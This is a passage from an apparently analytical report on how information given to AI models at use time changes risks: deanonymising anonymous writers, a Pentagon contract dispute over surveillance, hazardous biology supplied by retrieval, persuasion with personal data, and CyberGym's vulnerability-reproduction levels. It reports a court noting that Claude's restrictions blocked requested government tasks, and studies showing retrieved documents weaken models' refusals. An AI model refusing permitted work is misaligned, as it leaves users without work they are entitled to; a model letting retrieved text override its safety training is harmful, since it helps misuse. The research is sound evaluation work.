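Smaller tests also suggest that success depends on what people reveal. The agent named 13 of 25 Reddit users from academic forums, but only 9 of 36 who had asked for comments on their CVs in a forum for software engineers. The researchers had removed direct identifiers from the posts, and they attribute the lower figure to the second group writing about general software topics and giving few other personal details.

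Few tests have used truly anonymous people. Anthropic removed some identifying details from 125 interviews with scientists about their use of AI, then published them. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the interviews. It named 11 people, and the researchers judged 9 of the names to be right, though they could not fully verify them. Ko and colleagues used a different agent on the same collection and found six identities that public evidence supported.

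Ko and colleagues also identified ten people from 40 search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006. They picked these 40 because each repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or unusual interests. From 30 chatbot conversations, they identified one person, a member of their own group, and could confirm the name was right. These cases show that agents can identify people who expected to stay anonymous, but the samples are too small and too carefully chosen to measure how often they would succeed.

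A model may also identify a writer using what it learned in training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 unpublished anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The model named the right author for 55% of them, using only one review at a time, without web access or a list of candidates. Accuracy depended on how much of the author's other writing was in the training data, so the model's weights already contained much of the auxiliary data.

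If the model stays the same, posts written after its training can help an attacker only as input. The next model may memorize those posts in training, so an attacker would no longer need to collect them. Memorized posts may also have helped in the Reddit and Hacker News tests, since developers probably train on both sites. Lermen and colleagues reply that longer reasoning improved the results, which memory alone would not explain.

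### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Governments can buy the kind of records such systems would use. Bang and Gallagher report in *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance* that US agencies, including the Defense Department, have bought Americans' browsing histories and location data from commercial brokers. In early 2026, this practice became part of a contract dispute between the department and Anthropic, whose models ran on the department's classified networks.

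Anthropic wanted the contract to exclude the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive explained why on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. Powerful AI could then assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale.

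The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon's Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal. Salcedo (2026) reported in *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* that Parnell also said the Pentagon would not let any company dictate the terms of its operational decisions. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official said that Anthropic's two categories had considerable grey areas, and that it was unworkable to negotiate each use separately or to have Claude block one unexpectedly.

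Both sides may be right about the law, because they may mean different things by "surveillance". Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) told Gizmodo that the department's purchases of Americans' data are currently technically legal. If so, a promise to obey the law would not prevent the department from analysing that data with AI. CDT is not a neutral source, because it and the ACLU later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic's request for temporary relief (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

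The Decoder describes a leaked memo in which Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". This is one party's account of a private negotiation. The Pentagon did accept a limit on the use of bought data in its agreement with OpenAI, a competitor. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes wording, added on 2 March, that bars the use of its tools for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal information. Tech Policy Press objects that the wording covers only "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, which could leave people unprotected if their records happen to be in a large dataset.

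How much a language model would add depends on the records. Lermen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which knowing where someone was at four different times was enough to single out 95% of people in a mobile phone dataset. Location records, like film ratings, can therefore identify people without a language model. The model would add more by reading what people have written and summarising many people's lives cheaply. At $1 to $4 per profile, a million profiles would cost $1 million to $4 million.

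After the talks failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August as "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found the designation reasonable and rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026).

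In its February *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, Anthropic said that, to the best of its knowledge, its two exceptions had not affected a single government mission. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Both statements can be true if restrictions other than the two exceptions blocked those tasks.

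The September ruling leaves in place a ban on the military using Claude and on its contractors using it in their military work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. The rulings concern the department's treatment of a supplier, and neither decides whether the government may use AI to analyse the personal records it buys.

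## Giving a model hazardous knowledge it was not trained on

A developer can keep a dangerous subject out of a language model's training data, so that its weights hold little knowledge of it. If a user later gives the model a research paper on that subject, the model may be able to answer questions it could not answer before. Researchers have tested this with papers on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons.

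### From question to answer

In retrieval augmentation, engineers split a collection of documents into short passages. When a user asks a question, a search program ranks the passages by how well they match it. Some programs look for shared words and give rare words more weight. Others turn the question and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then find the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. The model receives the top few passages with the question and an instruction such as "answer using these documents", then writes its answer. For example, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, split English Wikipedia into about 20.5 million paragraphs and gave the model the five that best matched each question.

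A document added to the collection today can change the model's answers today, without any training.

A closed-book test gives the model only the question, so it measures what training has stored in the weights. An open-book test also supplies a passage containing the answer, so it mainly measures whether the model can read and use the passage. A real retrieval system falls between the two because its search sometimes misses the right passage.

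Suppose a model scores 25% closed-book, the rate expected from guessing among four answers, and 85% open-book. If the search finds the right passage for 20% of questions, and wrong passages don't affect the model's score, the system scores 37%. If a fuller collection raises that share to 50%, the system scores 55%, while the model's closed-book score stays at 25%.

### Models trained without hazardous biology

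In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The main models had the same design and amount of training, but the researchers removed different documents from the training data.

The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of 6,178 terms typical of papers on hazardous biology. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The weak filter was the same in that stage, but in a shorter final stage a small classifier checked the flagged documents and let some through.

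The researchers then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless facts related to bioweapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original set, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the models rated each answer separately, so they could not compare the options.

| Closed-book test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter | Guessing |
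|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown together | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% | 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% | – |

The strong filter removed all of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing when answers were rated separately, but only cut it from 18 points to 10 when the options were shown together. The remaining 10 points may come from leftover knowledge or from hints in the options. Neither filter did much damage to general ability.

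For the open-book test, the researchers took 1,000 abstracts from papers on hazardous biology and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 questions about them. They asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, which took part in the research, reports that without the abstracts the filtered model did little better than guessing, and with them it did almost as well as the unfiltered model.

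This experiment isolates the effect of the data better than the MizarVision case does, because O'Brien and colleagues kept the weights and questions the same and added only the abstracts. The filtered models lacked specific facts but had presumably learned enough English and general biology to interpret a paragraph containing those facts.

Filtering makes it harder to train the knowledge back into the weights. After further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one. Good text of this kind is also expensive. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, while supplying one published abstract costs almost nothing.

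The researchers also tried circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training that disrupts a model's internal processing when a harmful subject comes up. Filtered models with this safeguard resisted answering the biology questions even when the abstract contained the answer. Filtering and circuit breaking therefore complement each other, although no combination withstood every attack the researchers tried.

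All these models were small and unfinished. According to *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, EleutherAI's published notes on the unfiltered model, the models do not follow instructions and often repeat themselves. They could pick the right answer when given an abstract, but they could not have guided anyone through a project.

### Newer work on filtering

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much weaker effect, with the filtered model matching an unfiltered one trained with about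 one-thirtieth of the computing power.

On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing, but they did not get noticeably worse at biology or other subjects. Both kinds of filtering worked better in larger models, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger than the ones tested. However, these were closed-book tests, and only an open-book test could show whether a model that has rarely seen a medical term can still use a medical passage in the prompt.

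*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) extends this work to models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. The researchers trained models of several sizes with different amounts of filtering, then measured how much computing power it took to restore the lost ability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, concludes that filtering alone cannot stop people from retraining a model for harmful purposes. Retraining and retrieval are separate dangers, so a safeguard against one may not protect against the other.

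### What the model adds to the paper

As O'Brien and colleagues themselves object, anyone who can connect a model to a search tool can also use the tool directly, so the model may provide little uplift. The design of their open-book test supports this objection, because they asked for questions that would be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract, and such a person would hardly need a model to answer them.

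A model could help more when one abstract is not enough. A person would need about 33 hours to read 1,000 abstracts at two minutes each, while a model could search them for a particular detail much faster. A novice may also not know which paper to look for, or may not understand it. And when an experiment fails, the published method may not explain why, so the experimenter needs help troubleshooting.

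Models are good at written troubleshooting. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to a post by a researcher at the evaluation group METR (2026). But measuring uplift requires comparing novices who have a model with novices who have only the internet.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, made this comparison for work done on a computer. They gave 57 novices questions and design problems from eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the internet but no AI had also attempted four of the task sets, and novices with models beat them on three.

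Both groups could search, so this is evidence against the objection. But the language models often scored higher on their own than the novices who used them, so the novices may have gained mostly by passing on the models' answers. A high score does not show that they understood the work. In one task, a virology design problem, the researchers gave participants the key published paper and expected a model to help less as a result. This agrees with O'Brien and colleagues' view that a model adds less once a person has the right document.

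### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a much more realistic trial, run in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resembled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The models had no filters blocking dangerous topics.

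Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models helped most with growing cells, where 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of people without them, although that difference could be due to chance. People with models also tended to get further through each task. Across all the tasks combined, models made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

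Success was so rare that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting this. Its results make a very large benefit from the models of 2025 unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

The participants' conversations suggest why strong test scores did not carry over to the laboratory. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for a DNA assembly task. A novice may not notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching someone. People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells.

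Language models have improved a great deal since then, and people have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a newer but much smaller trial, a planning exercise without laboratory work, in which ten novices used the Beam model and ten used a competitor, Kimi K3. The developers concluded that neither model gave novices material help. But every participant had a model, so the trial could not show what either one added to ordinary search. The result was also not statistically significant.

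These trials suggest that the objection is weaker for work on a computer than for work in a laboratory. They also show that a correct answer about an abstract falls far short of a completed task. Hong and colleagues gave participants an equipped laboratory and materials and let them do the tasks separately, but only 9 of 153 finished the three core tasks. Someone planning an attack would also need to obtain the equipment and materials and make the steps work together.

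### Harmful questions and harmless documents

Retrieval usually makes answers better. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that access to Wikipedia raised the average quality of one small model's answers to factual questions from 2.15 to 2.95 on a five-point scale. But retrieval can make a model more likely to answer harmful questions, even if the documents are harmless.

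An and colleagues asked eleven models 5,592 questions that a safe model should refuse, with and without passages from Wikipedia. A separate model judged whether each answer was unsafe. Eight models behaved markedly differently with the passages, mostly by giving many more unsafe answers. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. The most robust model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed below about 1%.

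Harmful content in the passages explains only a small part of the increase. The researchers found such content in 5.3% of the sets of five passages. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 31.5% of questions when given those sets and to 7.9% when given harmless ones. Because the harmless sets were far more common, they accounted for about 82% of the unsafe answers, or about 7.5 percentage points of the 9.2% overall rate.

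In some of these answers, the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, it used a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS to advise someone on avoiding pursuit. In others, it added dangerous details from its own training, although the researchers had told it to use only the documents. In those cases, the documents made the model more willing to share knowledge it already had.

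An and colleagues suspect that safety training is part of the cause, because it mostly teaches models to refuse questions asked without documents. A request to summarise documents looks like a different task, so the refusals may not carry over. Gemma-7B gave few unsafe answers with documents, but it also refused 22% of harmless questions in a separate test, which suggests that it was simply bad at using the documents.

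Yu and colleagues tested four small open models and GPT-4o-mini with access to Wikipedia or the web. They also tested versions of the open models that other developers had modified to remove their tendency to refuse. The table shows how often each model refused one set of harmful requests.

| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web | Refusals removed, no retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96% | 68% | 55% | 6% |
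| Llama 3.2-3B | 98% | 86% | 88% | 79% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 98% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 81% | 79% | 47% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 85% | 89% | – |

Every model refused less often with retrieval. Yu and colleagues say that models with retrieval often behaved worse than versions altered to remove refusals. That was true on some tests for social bias, but the altered versions refused least on both sets of harmful requests.

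A model can also answer a harmful request harmlessly, so fewer refusals do not always mean more harm. With web access, Llama's refusals fell from 98% to 88%, but its average safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.88 out of 5. Qwen's score fell much further, from 4.91 to 4.14.

In the model that Yu and colleagues examined most closely, a single document caused most of the loss of safety, and adding more made little difference. Switching to a better search program did not make the model less safe either. On a separate fact-checking test, the better program found the right documents 50% of the time, compared with 17% for the other. Adding instructions to consider safety helped in most cases but rarely restored the original refusal rate.

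These results suggest that the change of task matters more than the quality of the documents. Both teams gave their models new instructions along with the documents, so the instructions to search or summarise may explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (May 2026) reported that the effect depended on the documents matching the request's topic, and that even pages promoting safety could make agents more harmful. Agents complied more when they had to use a search tool themselves than when they received the text directly.

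This is consistent with the result from the better search program, because a document can be on the right topic without containing the right fact. However, the results of a safety test run without documents may not hold once the model has them. Adding retrieval to a model that has passed its safety tests is therefore a reason to test it again, though developers' own rules may not require this. *RAG-Safety-Bench*, one of several newer test sets, specifically tests the safety of models that use retrieval.

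### Databases for trusted users

The weakness that O'Brien and colleagues found in filtering could help a company that keeps its model's weights private. The company could remove hazardous biology from the training data, put it in a separate database, and connect that database only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. Everyone would use the same weights, and the company could withdraw a user's access to the database at any time. This would not work for a model that anyone can download, because its users can connect it to any documents they have.

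*BioTIER* (2026), a set of questions for testing whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, suggests a way to decide what belongs in such a database. It separates a very small set of the most hazardous topics from a wider set of dual-use research. Developers would leave the most hazardous topics out of training and have models refuse general users' questions about them. Models with controlled access could cover the wider set for legitimate scientists. The October study of protein models describes another option, a training technique that can produce two models, one with the dual-use ability for trusted users and one without it.

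It is difficult to separate hazardous documents from harmless ones. On a test set with many biology papers, the list of terms in *Deep Ignorance* had 98% recall but only 44% precision, so more than half of the documents it flagged were not about hazardous biology. That may be acceptable for training data, since filtering hardly lowered general test scores. In a restricted database, each mistake could keep a useful document from a researcher who lacks permission to see it.

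Limiting access to a company's database also protects only information that users can't get elsewhere. A user without access can still paste a published paper into the model's input. Some proposals would therefore restrict the most hazardous data at its source. The title of *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) suggests this approach. Like withholding satellite images, it would work whichever model people use, and even if they use none, but it would also slow legitimate research. It would do little about papers already in circulation, so it would be most effective if applied to new data before publication.

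## Persuading people with their personal details

A language model given someone's age, job and political views could tailor its arguments to that person, without any change to its weights. Two experiments published in 2025 seemed to disagree about how much such details help. One appeared to show that six facts about a person made GPT-4 far more persuasive, while the other found that personal data helped only slightly.

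### Debating GPT-4

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) held 600 online debates with 900 people in the United States. Each participant argued for or against a proposition, such as that students should wear school uniforms. The debates had three timed stages and lasted about ten minutes in total. The researchers assigned sides at random, so some people defended views they did not hold. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

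The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. This gave four conditions with 150 debates each. The table compares the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent's side after the debate.

| Opponent | Odds, compared with a human without the details | 95% confidence interval |
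|---|---|---|
| Human with the details | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without the details | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with the details | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

GPT-4 with the details was clearly more persuasive than a human without them, but the 81.2% reflects both a different opponent and more data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the details isolates the effect of the data, which raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. If 40% of participants would have finished above a certain level of agreement without the details, the best estimate with them is 50%, with a plausible range of 39% to 60%.

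The original article treated this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04, below the usual limit of 0.05). The *Author Correction* (September 2026) changed the figure to 0.07 after fixing a calculation error, and it advises caution about attributing GPT-4's advantage to personal data alone. With groups this small, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the personal details raised the odds by at least about 84%, so it can't show whether the details were useless or very useful.

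The human debaters were not measurably more persuasive when they had the personal details, perhaps because they had no extra time to study them. GPT-4 may have used the same facts better, but that difference is borderline statistically significant based on the published intervals.

### A much larger experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Participants talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their opinion on one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

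Hackenburg and colleagues randomly chose which conversations would use personal data. In the first experiment, the data were the participant's initial rating and a written explanation of it. Later experiments added nine other facts, including age, ideology and party. Some conversations also used a reward model, a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. The researchers trained it partly on conversations with personal data, then randomly varied whether it received such data when choosing replies.

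On average, personal data added 0.43 points to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points. The table compares this with the other changes.

| What changed | Points added | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Reward model, with open models | 2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
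| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o, instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 | 2.91 to 4.09 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap between them to OpenAI's further training. Like personal data, the prompt to use facts left the weights unchanged, but its effect was about five times as large. The prompt was an instruction and gave the model no new information about the participant or the issue. It also made the models less accurate. With this prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts.

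Training the models to use personal data did not clearly make the data more useful. For models without training in persuasion, a weighted average of the published estimates gives a gain of about 0.39 points, close to the overall figure.

A gain of 0.43 points is about a twentieth of 8.5, so adding personal data to 20 conversations changes opinions about as much in total as holding one more conversation without it. Buying the data would therefore do little for a campaign that can easily reach more people, but a campaign that can't find more people willing to talk has more reason to want it. Small gains can also still matter across millions of conversations.

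### Why the results differ

Chance could explain the whole disagreement. In the larger experiment, people's final ratings varied by about 16 points around what their initial ratings would predict. Given that spread, a gain of 0.43 points is equivalent to raising the odds in the debates by roughly 5%, which is within Salvi and colleagues' interval. Their best estimate, a 48.7% increase, is equivalent to about 3.5 points, eight times the effect Hackenburg and colleagues found. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.43 points would take about 43,000 people, and the two GPT-4 conditions had 300 in total.

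The disagreement looked larger than it was because the two figures come from different comparisons. The widely quoted 81.2% comes from comparing GPT-4 with a human opponent, while the 0.43 points is the difference between AI models with and without personal data.

The kind of data also differed. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models more relevant information, including each person's own reasons for an opinion, yet found the smaller effect. This may be because participants could state their real views during the conversation, so the model could learn much of this information anyway. In the debates, people argued for an assigned side, so their words were a poor guide to what they believed, and facts about their background may have been more useful.

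Age, sex and party are also crude guides to what one person thinks. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, a 2024 experiment with single messages instead of conversations, found that tailoring GPT-4's messages to such attributes made them no more persuasive. One suggested reason was that GPT-4 might misjudge what narrow demographic groups believe. Critics warned against reading too much into this result, and Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that better models or methods might find an effect. Other kinds of data may work better. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that messages tailored to people's personalities or values can outperform generic ones.

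The format may matter too. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, which left little room for facts. Later evidence suggests this was a serious handicap. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. But when the AI had to write at human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Choosing the right argument for the listener may be more valuable when there is room for only one or two arguments, but neither of the 2025 experiments tested this.

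Both experiments measured opinions, and an effect on opinions may not carry over to actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people to sign real petitions. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. For example, a prompt to give information about the issue was the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. Personal data could likewise have a larger or smaller effect on actions than its 0.43-point effect on opinions.

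*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that personalised appeals for charitable donations raised more money than generic ones in only one of two experiments. Appeals tailored to a different kind of person than the recipient consistently did worse than generic ones. Someone who gathered personal details by linking the wrong online accounts might therefore do better with no details at all.

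The two experiments differed in so many ways that it is hard to choose among these explanations. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, found that experiments comparing AI with human persuaders gave widely varying results. No factor, such as the model or the type of conversation, significantly explained the variation on its own. Chance is the simplest explanation for the gap between the two 2025 experiments, and the larger experiment gives the better estimate for short political conversations.

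### Testing the data separately

Because it was plausible that personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive, researchers began explaining the effect before they had established it. Salvi and colleagues found almost no difference in writing style between GPT-4's arguments with and without the details, and suggested that the details had instead changed which issues GPT-4 raised. That may be true, but after the correction it is unclear whether the details made GPT-4 more persuasive.

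*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review based on an early version of the results, repeated the claim in a stronger form. It inferred that personalisation was crucial because GPT-4 significantly outperformed humans when it had personal details but not when it lacked them. This does not follow, because one result can be barely significant and another narrowly miss significance even though the two hardly differ. The inference requires a direct test of one condition against the other.

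The 81.2% was measured against a human debater, but *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), dated a month after the correction, describes it as the advantage over a persuader without personal data. In the paper's own experiment, the AI had personal data in all four persuasion conditions, and the control group saw neutral, unpersonalised texts. The experiment can therefore compare the models with one another, but it can't show what the personal data contributed.

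To measure the effect of a new input, researchers need to randomly assign people to two groups and use the same model with the same instructions for both, but provide the input for only one. A third group, for which the model receives another person's details, would show whether the details need to be accurate or whether any sign of personal attention is enough.

### Memory and longer contact

A company that runs a chatbot may hold years of a user's private messages, which are much more revealing than a short questionnaire. Neither of the 2025 experiments tested such data, or contact lasting months. The debates took about ten minutes, and the conversations took nine minutes on average. Participants in both experiments were also paid, so the results can't show whether using personal details would help persuade someone to start a conversation.

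*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is one of the closest tests so far. The researchers asked 992 people to talk with a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. In one group, the model received summaries of each person's earlier conversations. In another, it received a summary of a long questionnaire about their life and personality. The control group's model received no information about its users.

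People felt closer to the model as the days passed, but personal data made no measurable difference to this. Nor did it make them more likely to accept impossible suggestions from the AI in a test of overreliance. In the same test, people whose model remembered earlier conversations accepted plausible suggestions slightly more often. The amount they revealed about themselves also grew faster. If that increase in disclosure holds up, memory would gradually improve the model's input. But both findings about memory came from exploratory analyses that did not correct for the number of comparisons, so they need repeating.

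After the first day, both groups with personalised models reported being less inclined to follow the model's advice than the control group did. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the instructions on how to personalise answers, which the control group's model did not have, may explain the difference. On the first day, the memory group's model had these instructions but no earlier conversations to remember, so discomfort with a model that seems to know too much is unlikely to explain that group's response. A cleaner test would give every group's model the same instructions and vary only the personal information it received.

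Other recent studies involve longer contact but do not isolate the effect of personal data. *Talk2AI* (2026) randomly assigned 770 Italian adults to one of four models and followed them through four weekly conversations. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) followed up 47 people after about two weeks but did not measure the effects of months or years of exposure. *MERIT* (2026) uses histories covering more than ten years, but they belong to simulated people. They can therefore show whether a model finds and uses an old detail, but not whether that detail changes a real user's mind.

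## Finding software flaws with more information about the code

Personal details had such a small effect on persuasion that researchers needed tens of thousands of participants to detect it. Software flaws are easier to study because a computer can check whether an AI system has found one, and researchers can repeat the same task with more or less information to measure how a fixed model's success changes.

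### What descriptions and patches reveal

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do something its owner doesn't want, such as reveal private data or run a stranger's commands. In many serious cases, the program reads or writes outside the memory it reserved for a task, often because it doesn't check the size of a file or message.

Public databases such as Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) describe known vulnerabilities. A description may give the type of flaw, its cause and its rough location, but often doesn't include a working demonstration. A patch, the change to the code that fixes the flaw, reveals more because anyone who compares the old code with the new can see which lines the developers changed.

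*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. In one, an image program failed to check that part of a file was at least five bytes long, and the patch added that check. The median codebase had 387,491 lines and the median patch changed seven, so a patch greatly narrows the search for a flaw, much as a recent photograph of a missile launcher narrows the search for the launcher.

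### CyberGym's four levels of information

CyberGym tests whether AI agents can write an input that crashes the old version of a program but not the patched one, which indicates that the input triggered the flaw the patch fixed. To steal data or take control, an attacker would usually need to do much more than crash the program.

Wang and colleagues defined four levels of information, each including everything in the level before.

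| Level | What the agent receives | Comparable real situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The unrepaired code | Looking for unknown flaws |
| 1 | Also a description of the flaw, typically 24 words | Reading a public report |
| 2 | Also an error trace, which lists the functions running at the time of the crash | Reading a report that gives the exact location |
| 3 | Also the patch and the repaired code | Studying a fix that some users have not installed |

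They ran GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, at all four levels with the same agent software. The chart plots its success rate against the information it received. The dashed line marks a hypothetical capability threshold of 10%.

```
 18% |                                               * 17.1%
 15% |
 12% |                                * 13.1%
     | - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - - 10%
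  9% |                 * 9.4%
  6% |
  3% |  * 3.5%
  0% +------------------------------------------------------
        Level 0        Level 1        Level 2        Level 3
        code           + description  + error trace  + patch
```

The success rate rose from 3.5% to 17.1% as the agent received more information about the code. The weights and the agent software were the same at every level, so the increase comes from the added information. The short description made the largest difference, nearly tripling the success rate.

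GPT-4.1 might have memorized some of these flaws during training, but memorization does not seem to explain the results. With the code alone, it reproduced 5 of the 142 flaws (also 3.5%) disclosed after its training data ended. With descriptions, it reproduced 5.6% of these newer flaws and 9.7% of the older ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The descriptions may be more helpful than ordinary public reports. A language model wrote them from the developers' notes on each patch, after the researchers had discarded flaws with uninformative notes. The test also never supplies a patch without a description, although an attacker may have only the patch.

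### Reading a threshold from the curve

GPT-4.1's curve crosses the 10% threshold between level 1 and level 2. A developer who tested the model only with descriptions would report 9.4% and might conclude that it needed no further safeguards, but anyone who gave it error traces would have a system above the threshold.

The level at which the model crosses 10% is uncertain because each score is an estimate. With 1,507 tasks, the margin of error at level 1 is about 1.5 percentage points, so the true rate there may already exceed 10%. At level 2, the margin is about 1.7 points, and the true rate is very likely above 10%.

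The developer must then decide which level matches the information attackers can get. This is level 3 for open-source software with a published patch, because anyone can read the patch, and level 0 for a flaw that nobody has reported. If a software project started publishing error traces with its reports, the developer could read the new success rate from the existing curve without testing the model again.

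Each level on the curve is at least as informative as the one before, in Blackwell's sense, because a user can ignore the additions. But the spacing between levels doesn't measure how much information each one adds, such as when an error trace is given instead of only a description, so the steepness of the curve means little. Other kinds of information, such as a program's internal design documents, would need their own tests.

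A single test result measures an agent at only one level of information. Wang and colleagues' public leaderboard ranks agents only at level 1, so two systems with equal scores there could perform very differently when given only the code. The other levels are not difficult to measure, because Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, a public version of the test, offers them as settings. Wang and colleagues put the cost of a full run at about $3,000, so running all four levels would cost about $12,000 for a similarly priced model. Using their random subset of 300 tasks would cut this to about $2,400 but more than double the margins of error.

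### GPT-4 with and without a description

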